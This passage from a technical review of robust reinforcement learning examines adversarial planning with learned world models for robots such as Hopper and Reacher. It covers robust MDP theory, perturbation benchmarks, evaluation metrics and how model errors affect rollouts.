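*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2023) proves a closely related result for a different procedure, which repeatedly chooses the worst transition model for the current value function and then computes the policy's value under that model. The values fall each round but never drop below the robust value, and the largest error is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ each round. The first round produces $P_1$, and the adversary of Herremans and colleagues stops there because every further round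 needs a new value function and therefore more training. That training could take place inside the world model, without the robot, but the method would then have to change the networks.

### When the planner changes the policy

A planner searches for better actions instead of keeping the policy fixed. The score of a candidate action sequence is still never lower than the worst-case return from carrying out the whole sequence and then following the trained policy. The score can therefore be too optimistic about the adversary. It can also be too pessimistic about the robot's ability to recover, because the real robot can replan. These two errors may not cancel out.

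Optimism does harm mainly when it raises some plans' scores more than others. The planner searches for the highest score, so it favours the plans whose worst case the adversary has underestimated most.

Convergence is hard to guarantee for algorithms that improve a policy and an adversary in turn. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2025) describes a 1969 algorithm that saves time by holding the adversary's choices constant while it evaluates the policy, but can cycle forever among poor policies. A 1991 repair came with a proof of convergence, yet the paper shows that it can also loop forever, even in small games. In an ordinary Markov decision process, each round of policy improvement leaves the policy at least as good as before, but with an adversary, an improvement for one side can undo the other side's progress. The paper's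 corrected algorithm does converge, but it has to keep updating the adversary. The post-hoc planner never updates its adversary's target, so it cannot cycle in this way, but it also cannot correct a bad target.

### How the planner can reject the safer action

Suppose a planner compares two actions using rollouts of depth one, with no immediate rewards or discounting. The adversary chooses whether the first action leads to state X or state Y. The second action always leads to state Z.

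| State | Reached by | Nominal value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | First action | 10 | 2 |
| Y | First action | 8 | 7 |
| Z | Second action | 7 | 6 |

The adversary picks Y because it has the lowest nominal value, so the first action scores 8. The planner rejects the second action because it scores only 7. But the worst case after the first action is X, where only 2 is guaranteed, while the second action would have guaranteed 6.

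Longer rollouts do not correct the choice. The adversary still picks Y at the first step, so the rollout never visits X. By the ordering above, the first action's score is at least Y's robust value, 7, and the second action's score is at most Z's nominal value, also 7, so at best the two actions tie.

If the adversary could not reach Y, longer rollouts could help. The first rollout would score X at 10, but a deeper one would continue from X and let the adversary interfere again, so the score could fall towards 2. Depth therefore helps when the adversary has already led the rollout to a dangerous state, but not when it has passed over that state for a safer one with a lower nominal value.

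Some states are good only as long as nothing else goes wrong. Wang and colleagues tested their method on a grid where an agent must walk to a goal past a cliff. The agent moves as intended 90% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction. It receives a reward of -1 for each step, -10 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start, and 100 for reaching the goal. The best policy under these nominal probabilities follows the cliff edge because that route is short, but the best policy under the worst probabilities in the uncertainty set stays away from the edge. A nominal value function therefore assigns high values to the squares beside the cliff, while a robust one assigns them much lower values.

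In a continuous state space, the adversary can reach only a small ball of states around each prediction, so the comparison depends on the directions of two gradients: that of the value the adversary lowers and that of the robust value. In the earlier example with gradient $(3,4)$, the adversary shifts the state by $(-0.036,-0.048)$. If the robust value has gradient $(6,8)$, this shift lowers it by 0.6, the most possible for a shift of that length. If the robust value has gradient $(8,-6)$, the shift leaves it unchanged, although an equally long shift in another direction would have lowered it by 0.6. To a first approximation, the adversary achieves a fraction of the possible harm equal to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The fraction is half at 60 degrees, and beyond 90 degrees the shift improves the robot's true worst case.

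### States that are bad under both value functions

Herremans and colleagues reply that the two value functions often assign low values to the same states. A Hopper that is falling beyond recovery will do badly whether or not an adversary interferes further, and both values are exactly zero once the episode has ended. They still list the use of the nominal value function as a limitation and call for a better theoretical understanding of it.

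The argument holds where failure is permanent and worse than anything else that could happen. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi et al., 2025) formalizes this condition by assuming a fail state that earns no reward and that the agent can never leave under any model in the uncertainty set. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state can be worth less. A fallen Hopper is close to such a state, because a robot that hops well earns a positive reward at nearly every step.

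The adversary must also be able to cause such a failure within the rollout. In the Hopper, an adversary that used its whole allowance on the torso angle could tilt an upright robot past the limit in four steps, if the robot did not correct the tilt. A 40-step rollout therefore gives the adversary many chances to make the robot fall.

Although the nominal and robust value functions agree about fallen robots, they may rank upright robots differently. A fast, forward-leaning posture may have a high nominal value because the trained policy normally keeps its balance, but a low robust value because one more disturbance would tip the robot over. In Reacher, the robot cannot fall, so the argument from termination gives no reason to expect the two value functions to agree.

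### Planners that work out the robust value

Shazman and colleagues avoid the problem by building a tree of possible futures. Their method, Robust Sparse Sampling, samples several next states for every action, then does the same from each of those states, down to a fixed depth. It then estimates values from the bottom up, with the adversary at each level minimizing the robust estimate from the level below, as the robust Bellman operator requires. In the example above, a deep enough tree would find the 2 behind X.

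With enough samples and depth, the policy's robust value is guaranteed to come within any chosen error of the best possible one. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states, but it depends heavily on the other parameters. Suppose there are two actions, the discount factor is 0.9, returns cannot exceed 10, and the uncertainty set lets the adversary move 10% of the probability. To come within 1 point of the optimum, the theorem's formula requires 11 levels and about 62 million samples per action at every node. The full tree would have about $10^{89}$ branches.

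Smaller trees can still be useful. In two benchmark problems with misspecified dynamics, Robust Sparse Sampling had far fewer catastrophic failures than the same search without an adversary. But Robust Sparse Sampling needs a finite list of actions, whereas a robot's torques vary continuously.

*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) also describes exact robust values as generally intractable during planning, because the tree grows exponentially and every node needs its own search for the worst transition. Its planner searches only outcomes it has already sampled and uses the total probability of the outcomes it left out to bound the error. Adversarial rollouts take much less computation than either tree search because they follow one path per plan and use the nominal value function instead of recursion.

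### What lookahead gives without an adversary

Planning ahead can make an agent less dependent on its value function even if no adversary takes part. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, proved a bound for an agent that plans $H$ steps with a learned model and adds a learned value at the end. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, adapted it to agents of the TD-MPC2 type. In the limit of long training, the planner's return falls short of the optimum by at most

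$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^{H}}\left[C+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\frac{\gamma^{H}(1+\gamma^{2})}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}\,\epsilon_v\right],\qquad C=\epsilon_m\left[R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t\,\gamma^{t}+H\gamma^{H}V_{\max}\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error in the estimated value of the policy, and $\epsilon_p$ is the loss from imperfect planning. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the largest total variation distance between the real and the learned transitions. $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are upper limits on the reward and the value.

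Lin and colleagues compare this with a greedy policy, which looks only one step ahead. Planning $H$ steps reduces the dependence on value errors by at least a factor of $\gamma^{H-1}$, which is 0.68 at $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=40$. The term outside the brackets also shrinks, so the full coefficient of $\epsilon_v$ is about 49 times smaller than for the greedy policy. It is about five times smaller at a depth of five, and about three times smaller at TD-MPC2's default depth of three.

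This can matter because learned values can be badly wrong. Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return over 100 episodes. The error was 15% for a hopper that had to stand and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 action dimensions. They attribute much of this error to a mismatch during training, when the planner collects the data but the value function estimates the policy's return. Training then doesn't correct overestimated values for states that only the policy would visit. MBPO avoids this mismatch because its policy collects the training data. The post-hoc planner can still cause a related problem if it steers the robot into states that the policy seldom visited during training.

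The term $C$ captures the drawback of lookahead, which is that a planner relying on its model for more steps is more exposed to the model's errors. The bound is numerically very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. With $V_{\max}$ set to 100, the sum simplifies and model error contributes $19{,}800\,\epsilon_m$ at every depth, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_m$ is below about 0.005. But when the simulator is noise-free and the network predicts a Gaussian, the total variation distance between them is 1, its maximum, however narrow the Gaussian.

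The theorem also doesn't guarantee robustness to changed physics. A heavier torso, for example, makes both the world model and the value function inaccurate. Planning further ahead makes the agent rely more on the model and less on the value function. This helps if the extra weight causes less error in the model's predictions over the next few steps than in the value function's estimate of the return after them.

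### Regret under adversarial disturbances

Stronger results exist for linear systems. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that obey $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the control and $w_t$ a disturbance, with a cost that is quadratic in the state and the control. At every step, the controller receives the exact values of the next $k$ disturbances and plans for those $k$ steps by ordinary MPC, without modeling an adversary beyond them.

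MPC is optimal when the disturbances are random, independent and zero on average, but not when an adversary picks them. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, all the coefficients are 1 and the disturbance lies between −1 and 1. The best controller that knows one disturbance cancels the sum of the state and that disturbance completely as long as the sum stays between −1 and 1, and its worst average cost is 1 per step. Their formula for MPC cancels only 62% of the sum, because it weighs the cost of control assuming no further disturbances. Against a constant disturbance of 1, its average cost works out at 1.38 per step.

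The loss shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. Yu and colleagues measure it by dynamic regret, the extra cost compared with a controller that knew every disturbance from the start. Over $T$ steps, the regret of MPC is at most of order $\lambda^{2k}T+1$, where $\lambda<1$ depends on the system. The number of known disturbances, $k$, therefore only has to grow logarithmically in $T$ to keep the total regret bounded, and no controller can keep it bounded with a lower order of growth. In this setting, a planner that ignores the adversary does almost as well as one that plans against it.

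This result relies mainly on exact predictions of disturbances. When a robot's body changes, the extra weight acts like a disturbance at every step, but the world model does not predict it, and Yu and colleagues leave inexact predictions to future work. The result also depends on linearity. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching* (2026) constructs environments in which MPC does exponentially worse than the best policy with the same exact information about the next $\ell$ steps. With $A$ actions, MPC collects at most a fraction $A^{1-\ell/2}$ of that policy's return, which is one sixteenth for two actions and ten steps of lookahead.

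## How robustness to environment changes is measured

Experimenters measure robustness by changing a physical parameter, such as the mass of a robot's torso, and recording how much reward the agent still collects. The theory concerns the worst case over infinitely many transition models, which can't all be tested.

### The perturbation sweep

The usual test has changed little since Pinto and colleagues used it in 2017. They trained policies under the standard physics of MuJoCo, the simulator behind Hopper and similar tasks. They then stopped all learning and ran the policies across a range of values for one simulator parameter. Average return is plotted against that parameter, and a robust agent's curve stays high over a wide range.

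They varied the torso mass of the Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D (both 3.53 in training) and of HalfCheetah, a running robot (6.36 in training). For a pendulum on a cart, they varied the pendulum's mass (4.89 in training). They then varied friction in the same environments. They left out Swimmer because changes in mass and friction hardly affect it, so any agent could appear robust there.

Herremans and colleagues applied the sweep to their planner. They trained five agents from different random seeds and ran each for 20 episodes per setting, so every point on a curve is based on 100 episodes. They compared the trained policy alone, the planner without an adversary, and the planner with one. All three use the same trained networks, so differences in training can't explain differences between their results. For the Hopper, they kept Pinto and colleagues' two parameters, torso mass and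 friction, to avoid choosing changes that happened to suit their method. They had no such precedent for Reacher's two parameters, joint damping and gear ratio, because Pinto and colleagues did not test Reacher.

### What the parameters do in Hopper and Reacher

The trained policy pushes too weakly for a heavier Hopper torso and too hard for a lighter one. MuJoCo stores a body's mass separately from its rotational inertia, so code that increases only the mass makes the torso harder to lift but no harder to spin about its own centre, which doesn't quite match the effect of a real load.

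Friction limits the sideways force between foot and floor to a multiple of the force pressing them together. If the foot presses down with 100 newtons, it can push backwards with up to 100 newtons at a friction coefficient of 1, and up to 50 at a coefficient of 0.5. Lowering friction makes no difference until the limit falls below the force the policy uses, and then the foot slides. A plot of performance against friction can therefore stay flat as friction falls and then drop suddenly.

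Reacher is an arm with two joints that moves in a plane. The agent applies a torque at each joint to bring the tip to a randomly placed target, and an episode lasts 50 steps. Besides the loss for distance from the target, the reward includes a penalty on the squared actions. The gear ratio $g$ converts the action $a$ into a torque, and the damping $d$ resists motion in proportion to the joint's speed $\omega$. For a single joint with inertia $I$, ignoring the other joint,

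$$I\,\frac{d\omega}{dt}=g\,a-d\,\omega .$$

Under a constant action, the joint settles at the speed $ga/d$. Doubling the gear ratio or halving the damping doubles that speed. Doing both quadruples it, which makes the arm likely to overshoot its target. If both parameters double, the final speed stays the same, but the joint reaches it in half the time.

Researchers change two parameters together because a separate curve for each cannot show how they interact. Pinto and colleagues varied mass and friction together on the Hopper and HalfCheetah and plotted the results as heatmaps, with one cell for each pair of values. Herremans and colleagues also tested changing two parameters at once.

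In Reacher, an environment change can also lower the return of a policy that is robust to it. With half the gear ratio, the agent needs twice the action to produce the same torque, which quadruples the action penalty, so even a perfect policy would score lower. To separate this effect from a lack of robustness, an experimenter can train a new policy under the changed physics and use its return as the reference. This requires another training run for each changed environment, and sweeps usually omit it.

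### Three benchmark suites

Scores from different papers are hard to compare when each group builds its own altered environments. *RRLS: Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) offers a standard set with six MuJoCo tasks: Hopper, HalfCheetah, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant, a humanoid that has to stand up, and a pendulum on a cart. One type of uncertainty set consists of ranges for up to three physical parameters. The other lets an adversary push on chosen points of the body, with each component of the force between −3 and 3. The standard test spaces values evenly over each parameter's range and runs the agent at every combination, keeping the physics fixed during each run.

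The ranges tested limit what the scores can measure. In RRLS, the Hopper's torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, but the nominal mass is 3.53. Every torso in the test is lighter than the one the agent trained with, so the scores don't measure whether a method helps the robot carry a load.

The Real-World RL Suite, from *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), covers more of the difficulties of running on real machines, including delays, noisy or stuck sensors and safety limits. Its four tasks are a cart-pole, a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid, with 15 adjustable physical parameters in total. In Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' tests, many changes to these parameters made a fully trained policy fail completely.

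The suite can also change the physics from one episode to the next. It either draws each value independently or raises the value gradually and then resets it, as if a part wore out and was replaced. There are four difficulty levels. For the cart-pole, whose nominal pole length is 1, the length ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 at the easiest level and from 0.3 to 3.0 at the hardest. The humanoid's levels are less suitable for testing a frozen agent. Its nominal joint damping is 0.1, but the easiest level ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, and only the hardest includes the nominal value. The levels were meant for agents that keep learning while the physics change.

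*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three, with over 60 tasks that include robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of agents. It groups disturbances by where they enter: the state the agent observes, the reward it observes, its action, or the environment itself. Random noise or an adversary can act at any of these points. Environment disturbances can also change the robot's own dynamics, for example by lengthening its torso, or its surroundings, for example by adding wind. The user chooses whether disturbances come at every step, once per episode or at intervals. One adversary is a language model that is given the task description and the current state and reward, and returns a false state for the agent to observe.

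For a planner that works with frozen networks, the relevant setting is what Gu and colleagues call post-training, where disturbances begin only after learning ends. They used this setting to test agents with noisy observations and actions. Their main tests of changed dynamics also disturbed the agents during training, so those scores are little evidence of how well a frozen agent handles new dynamics.

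### Four summaries of the same curve

Suppose three invented Hopper agents produce these returns at five torso masses.

| Agent | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 (nominal) | 4.0 | 4.5 | Mean | Worst | Fall from nominal to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast | 2,800 | 3,300 | 3,400 | 3,100 | 600 | 2,640 | 600 | 82% |
| B, careful | 2,300 | 2,450 | 2,500 | 2,450 | 2,000 | 2,340 | 2,000 | 20% |
| C, stands still | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

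Agent A has the highest mean return, and B has the highest worst-case return. C has the smallest relative decline even though it never moves, because it collects Hopper's one point per step for staying upright at any mass. Relative decline is therefore useful only when reported with the nominal return.

The mean depends on which masses the experimenter tests. If a sixth test at a mass of 5.0 gave A 200 points and B 1,800, A's mean would fall to 2,233 and B's to 2,250, so B would now rank above A.

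A cumulative distribution avoids reducing the curve to one number by showing, for every possible score, the share of tests in which the agent reached it. A reaches 2,500 points in four of the five tests and B in only one, but B reaches 1,500 in all five and A in four. The two distributions cross, so the choice between the agents depends on what score the operator needs. Pinto and colleagues drew similar plots by sorting 50 trained policies per task from worst to best, but theirs show variation between training runs rather than between different physics.

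Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest conditional value-at-risk, which here could mean averaging the results at the two worst masses. That gives 1,700 for A and 2,150 for B. A single unlucky test affects this average less than it affects the minimum.

Trained agents can also rank differently on average and worst-case return. On the Hopper with three changing parameters, Zouitine and colleagues compared domain randomization with M2TD3, which trains a policy against an adversary that chooses the physical parameters. Domain randomization had the higher average return, 1,688 against 1,193. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return, 274 against 245, but the standard deviation across ten seeds was more than 130 for both, so that difference may be chance. Both worst-case returns are low for the Hopper, where returns can exceed 3,000. When the parameter ranges include almost no mass and very little friction,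 the worst case mainly reflects physics that no robot will encounter.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Reinforcement learning papers often report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so that a few odd runs don't dominate a comparison. In their 2024 paper on robust training, Herremans and colleagues reported the ordinary mean instead, because dropping outliers can make an agent look better than it is.

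Suppose an agent scores 3,000 in six of eight runs and falls early in the other two, scoring 300 each time. The ordinary mean is 2,325. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so it is 3,000, the same as if the agent had never fallen. It does not reflect the two falls, which matter to an engineer assessing robustness.

The objection is sound, but the ordinary mean still averages the failures together with the successes. An agent that always scores 2,325 has the same mean as one that falls a quarter of the time. For the Hopper, it would help to report both the mean and the share of episodes that end in a fall.

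### Searching for the worst case

A sweep over one parameter finds the worst value by testing each one. With ten values per parameter, sweeping two parameters together requires 100 settings, three requires 1,000 and six requires a million. At 20 full Hopper episodes per setting, a three-parameter sweep requires 20 million actions, which is a lot of computation for a planner that evaluates thousands of predicted transitions before each action.

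CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, is an alternative. It draws sets of physical parameters from a Gaussian, runs the agent under each set, then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the sets that gave the lowest returns. It needs no gradient of the return with respect to mass or friction, which a simulator may not provide.

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, used both kinds of search in a training method called IWOCS. IWOCS trains an ordinary policy, searches for the physics under which that policy does worst, trains another policy for those physics, and repeats. At each state, the combined agent uses the lowest of its learned value estimates. The final scores for both versions came from a uniform grid.

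IWOCS averaged 2.04 with grid search and 1.88 with CMA-ES over 11 test settings, on a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. Grid search scored higher in nine settings, tied in one and scored lower in one. The differences were mostly small, so CMA-ES seems good enough for two or three parameters. But the comparison is indirect, because it measures how good the final agents were, not which search found the lower return for the same agent. It also doesn't test CMA-ES with many parameters, where a grid is impractical and CMA-ES would be most useful.

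The scale can be misleading because it divides by the gap between ordinary training and M2TD3, so a modest gain becomes a large score when that gap is small. The grid-search average includes scores of 6.52 and 4.94 from the two Hopper settings, and would be 1.22 without them.

A grid can also miss the worst case. For the humanoid, the worst parameter values that Zouitine and colleagues list for IWOCS are all a whole number of fixed steps above 0.1. This pattern fits a grid of ten values per parameter that stops one step short of the upper limit. In all ten runs, the first search ended at 7.21 and 14.41, the highest values of the two parameters on such a grid, but RRLS gives upper limits of 8 and 16 for this task. The true worst case may therefore lie above the highest values tested.

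Noise causes the opposite error. An agent might perform equally well at all 1,000 grid points, with scores that vary between episodes by a standard deviation of 500. If the experimenter averages five episodes per grid point, the lowest average will typically be about 725 below the agent's true mean score by chance. Rerunning the few lowest-scoring grid points with new episodes corrects this.

### How a sweep can mislead

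The most obvious risk for a method with hand-set limits is that the limits are tuned to the same environment changes used in testing, and Herremans and colleagues do not say which changes they tuned on. Their plots of how radius and rollout depth affect the Hopper use torso mass and friction, the same two parameters as the main tests. If curves like these guided the settings, the main results partly reflect a good fit to those particular changes. Taking the parameters from Pinto and colleagues does not prevent this, but tuning on friction and testing on mass would.

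Few papers train many agents. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 per task and Zouitine and colleagues trained ten, but Herremans and colleagues trained three in 2024 and five in 2026. Both Herremans papers report 95% bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the agents' average scores. Such an interval cannot extend beyond the scores of the best and worst agents. With three agents, there is a 25% chance that the true median lies outside that range, because all three may fall on the same side of the median. With five, the chance is about 6%. An interval from three agents therefore falls well short of 95% certainty, at least for the median, however many episodes each agent runs.

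Post-hoc methods can be compared with the plain policy agent by agent, because the planner and the policy share the same five sets of networks. Subtracting one score from the other for each agent can show a consistent improvement that separate intervals would hide. If the planner made no difference, the chance of all five agents improving would be only 1 in 32.

The tests also differ from the theory in how often the environment can change. A sweep keeps the torso at one mass for a whole episode, while the adversary in the planner may choose a new disturbance at every step. Because a set of torso masses is not rectangular, the two can have different worst cases. Good results in a sweep therefore don't confirm the stronger guarantee against changes at every step, and an agent that prepares for such changes may look needlessly cautious in the sweep.

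Pinto and colleagues came closer to the theory in a separate test, where they trained an adversary for each fixed policy to push on the agent. RRLS allows similar tests, but the scores are comparable only if the agents face equally strong adversaries. Zouitine and colleagues tested agents from two robust training methods against the adversaries used in their training. They warn against ranking the methods by the results because the adversaries had different powers.

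Finally, an agent can have a higher curve because it is better at the task, not because it is more robust. Pinto and colleagues' best adversarially trained walker scored 5,854 under the nominal physics, against 5,418 for the best ordinary one, so an 8% lead at other masses would show no extra robustness. Planning can also raise the nominal return, with or without an adversary, because it searches for better actions than the policy proposes. A fair comparison therefore takes the gap between the curves at the nominal point and checks whether it widens as the physics change.

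## Ablations on model error and long rollouts

An ablation removes or changes one part of a planner and retests it to find out how much that part contributes. Herremans and colleagues ran three ablations relevant to errors in the world model. They switched off the rule that ends a rollout when the ensemble's predictions disagree, varied the depth of the rollouts, and varied the adversary's radius.

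### How a planner exploits its model

Suppose 512 candidate plans would all earn the same return on the real robot, but the world model's predicted return for each has a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The return of the highest-scoring plan will then be overestimated by about 3 points. Choosing the highest score partly selects for overestimation, and the overestimate tends to grow as the search considers more plans.

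*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* compared how close each plan came to its goal in the world model and in the simulator, using a maze task. Gradient descent on the actions kept improving the result predicted by the model but not the result in the simulator, so the gap grew. The cross-entropy method, which samples plans, left practically no gap.

Herremans and colleagues' planner also chooses actions by sampling, but sampling is not always enough. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient TDMPC*, improved an agent of the TD-MPC family and checked its planner for this problem. They planned three actions ahead from stored states with MPPI, using one dynamics network and one value network. By the estimate of those two networks, the resulting plans were far better than the trained policy's action. In the simulator they returned much less, and often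 less than the policy's action. When the planner averaged its scores over four dynamics networks and two value networks, it predicted a smaller advantage, which agreed more closely with the simulator. (The simulator scores still ended with a learned value, so an error shared by both value networks would not show up.)

Changes to the robot can take a rollout outside the training data, as can the adversary's shifts and the planner's unusual actions. A heavier torso puts the Hopper in postures that were rare in training, so a rollout may begin in an unfamiliar state.

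### A bound on the damage

Janner and colleagues bounded how far a policy's real return $\eta[\pi]$ can fall below its return in the model, $\hat\eta[\pi]$:

$$\eta[\pi]\;\ge\;\hat\eta[\pi]-\frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi\big).$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the total variation distance between real and predicted transitions, averaged at each time step over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, with the largest average used. The policy shift $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the new policy and the data-collecting policy.

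The proof compares the new policy with the old one in the real environment, and then the old policy in the real environment with the new one in the model. Both comparisons include the policy shift, but only the second includes the model error, so policy shift counts about twice as much as model error in the deduction. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the deduction is $19{,}800\,\epsilon_m+40{,}000\,\epsilon_\pi$. A policy shift of 1% alone contributes 400 to the deduction, four times the maximum possible return of 100.

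MBPO uses short rollouts that branch off from real states, and for these the literal bound recommends a length of zero, meaning no use of the model at all. Janner and colleagues found this too pessimistic. When they measured the model's error under new policies, it rose as the policies moved away from the old one, but more slowly for models trained on more data. They therefore replaced the original estimate of the error under the new policy, $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$, with one based on these measurements, $\epsilon_{m'}$. For rollouts of $k$ steps, the deduction then simplifies to

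$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right].$$

Adding one step to the rollout lowers the first term in the bracket by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by $\epsilon_{m'}$. Longer rollouts therefore help as long as $\epsilon_{m'}$ is below $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the model error must be less than 67% of the policy shift for going beyond 40 steps to help, and less than 49% for going beyond 70.

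Herremans and colleagues cite this work as showing that both adversarial shifts and departures from the trained policy raise the bound on the model error. The bound has a term for departures from the policy, but none for adversarial shifts. The shifts would have to count as model error, and the total variation distance between a very narrow prediction and a shifted copy of it is close to 1, however small the shift. The theory supports the general concern but can't be used to choose a radius or a depth.

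### Ending a rollout where the models disagree

The planner ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement, the largest distance between any two networks' predictions, exceeds the threshold $h$. If three networks predict forward speeds of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 and agree on everything else, the disagreement is 0.6.

The theory behind this rule, in *MOReL*, assumes a stronger detector, which labels a state and action as familiar only if it can guarantee that the model's error there is below some limit $\alpha$. Low disagreement does not guarantee this, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In post-hoc planning, the networks always share a mistake because they all learned the nominal physics. If the torso gets heavier, all seven may agree on a prediction that fits the original, lighter torso. Disagreement rises only if the extra weight takes the robot into unfamiliar states.

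When the detector does work, ending the rollout limits the harm from model error. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) bounds the difference in return between rollouts in the model and the same rollouts in the real environment, starting from the same states. This difference can build up only until the rollout ends. The bound depends on the real dynamics, which are unknown, so it cannot be used directly to set a threshold.

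### The value of an unfinished plan

Herremans and colleagues leave open how to score an unfinished plan. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes termination, after which no further reward follows, from truncation, where only the calculation stops and a value estimate can stand in for the remaining reward.

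Suppose a Hopper plan earns 3 points per step for three steps, then reaches a state with a nominal value of 300, where the ensemble disagrees about the next prediction. With a discount factor of 0.99, the plan's score depends almost entirely on how the method handles that disagreement.

| Treatment of the disputed step | Score |
|---|---|
| End the rollout and add the nominal value | 300 |
| Continue, with a penalty for an estimated error of 0.1 | 299.5 |
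| End the rollout and add nothing | 9 |
| Move to a HALT state that costs 3 points per step forever | −282 |

*MOReL* uses the HALT state. If the cost per step equals the largest possible reward, no real outcome can be worse, so a policy cannot gain by heading for states where the model might be too generous. *MOReL* proves that a policy's value under this rule exceeds its real value by at most

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)+\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha ,$$

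where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)$ is the error in the learned distribution of starting states. The experiments compared this with training a policy in the same kind of model without any safeguard. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the unprotected policy did well at first, then often deteriorated quickly after a few hundred updates. With the HALT state, learning was stable.

A milder version of the same idea is to add nothing to the return after a rollout is cut off. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this amounts to planning with a HALT state that gives zero reward. It discourages unfamiliar plans only if rewards are positive, as they are in Hopper.

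The penalty in the second row comes from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020), which extends MBPO to learn from recorded data. *MOPO* replaces the reward with $r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ is an upper bound on the model's error. If the bound holds and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalized return in the model never exceeds the real return. In practice, *MOPO* estimates $u$ from the variance that the networks predict, which isn't guaranteed to bound the error. The paper argues that a penalty has an advantage over a hard threshold because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to states near the recorded data.

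One version of this penalty has nearly the same effect as the adversary. If the value function's slope is at most $L$ and the predicted next state is within $u$ of the real one, the penalty is $\gamma L u$. With a slope of 5 and an error of 0.06, that is about 0.3 points, which is also what an adversary with a radius of 0.06 deducts on that slope. The adversary uses the local slope and the same radius everywhere, while *MOPO* uses the steepest slope and an error estimate that grows where data are scarce. A planner could combine the two by letting the adversary's radius grow with the disagreement. Herremans and colleagues instead stop the rollout, which also stops the adversary.

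To estimate the size of that side effect, suppose two plans are each worth 300 points without an adversary, with a value slope of 5 at every predicted state. The plan that stays in familiar states undergoes 40 shifts and loses about 9.8 points. The plan that enters unfamiliar states ends after three steps and loses 0.9. If the nominal value fills in for the missing steps, the shorter plan leads by about nine points, and MPPI at a temperature of 0.5 gives it nearly 90 times the weight. Subtracting the same loss per shift for its 37 missing shifts would remove most of this advantage.

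A worse case is when the ensemble's predictions disagree at the first step of every candidate. All the scores then equal the nominal value of the current state, so the planner cannot rank the candidates, and the weighted average consists mostly of random actions. Code for a real robot should fall back on the trained policy when this happens.

A threshold can also be too strict. In Ni and colleagues' method, the agent trains on rollouts that end when disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile of the disagreement on the recorded data. Over 12 locomotion datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the average score was 80.1 with the loosest threshold, which was the largest disagreement in the data. It fell to 69.6 at the 99.9% quantile, 45.1 at 99% and 22.5 at 90%, the strictest threshold. When rollouts were cut off early, training relied too heavily on the value estimates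 at the end of each rollout, and those estimates were far too high. The loosest threshold let many rollouts run for hundreds of steps.

A post-hoc planner is less exposed to this failure because its value function is frozen, so an overestimate cannot feed back into further training. Setting the threshold by quantile would still suit it well, because the training data are already available and the thresholds of 5.0 on Hopper and 0.05 on Reacher could be expressed on a common scale.

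### Reacher without truncation

Herremans and colleagues tested the truncation rule on Reacher. With the rule, the planner was more robust than the unmodified policy, but without it the planner did worse than that policy.

Reacher's state makes such a failure plausible. Gymnasium describes each joint angle by its cosine and sine, whose squares must add up to 1, and includes the target's coordinates in the state. The adversary may shift a predicted state by 0.3, so it could lower a cosine from 1 to 0.7 while leaving the sine at 0, which matches no real angle. It can also move the target, which no change in damping or gear ratio could do. The world model was never trained on such states, so its predictions from them are unreliable.

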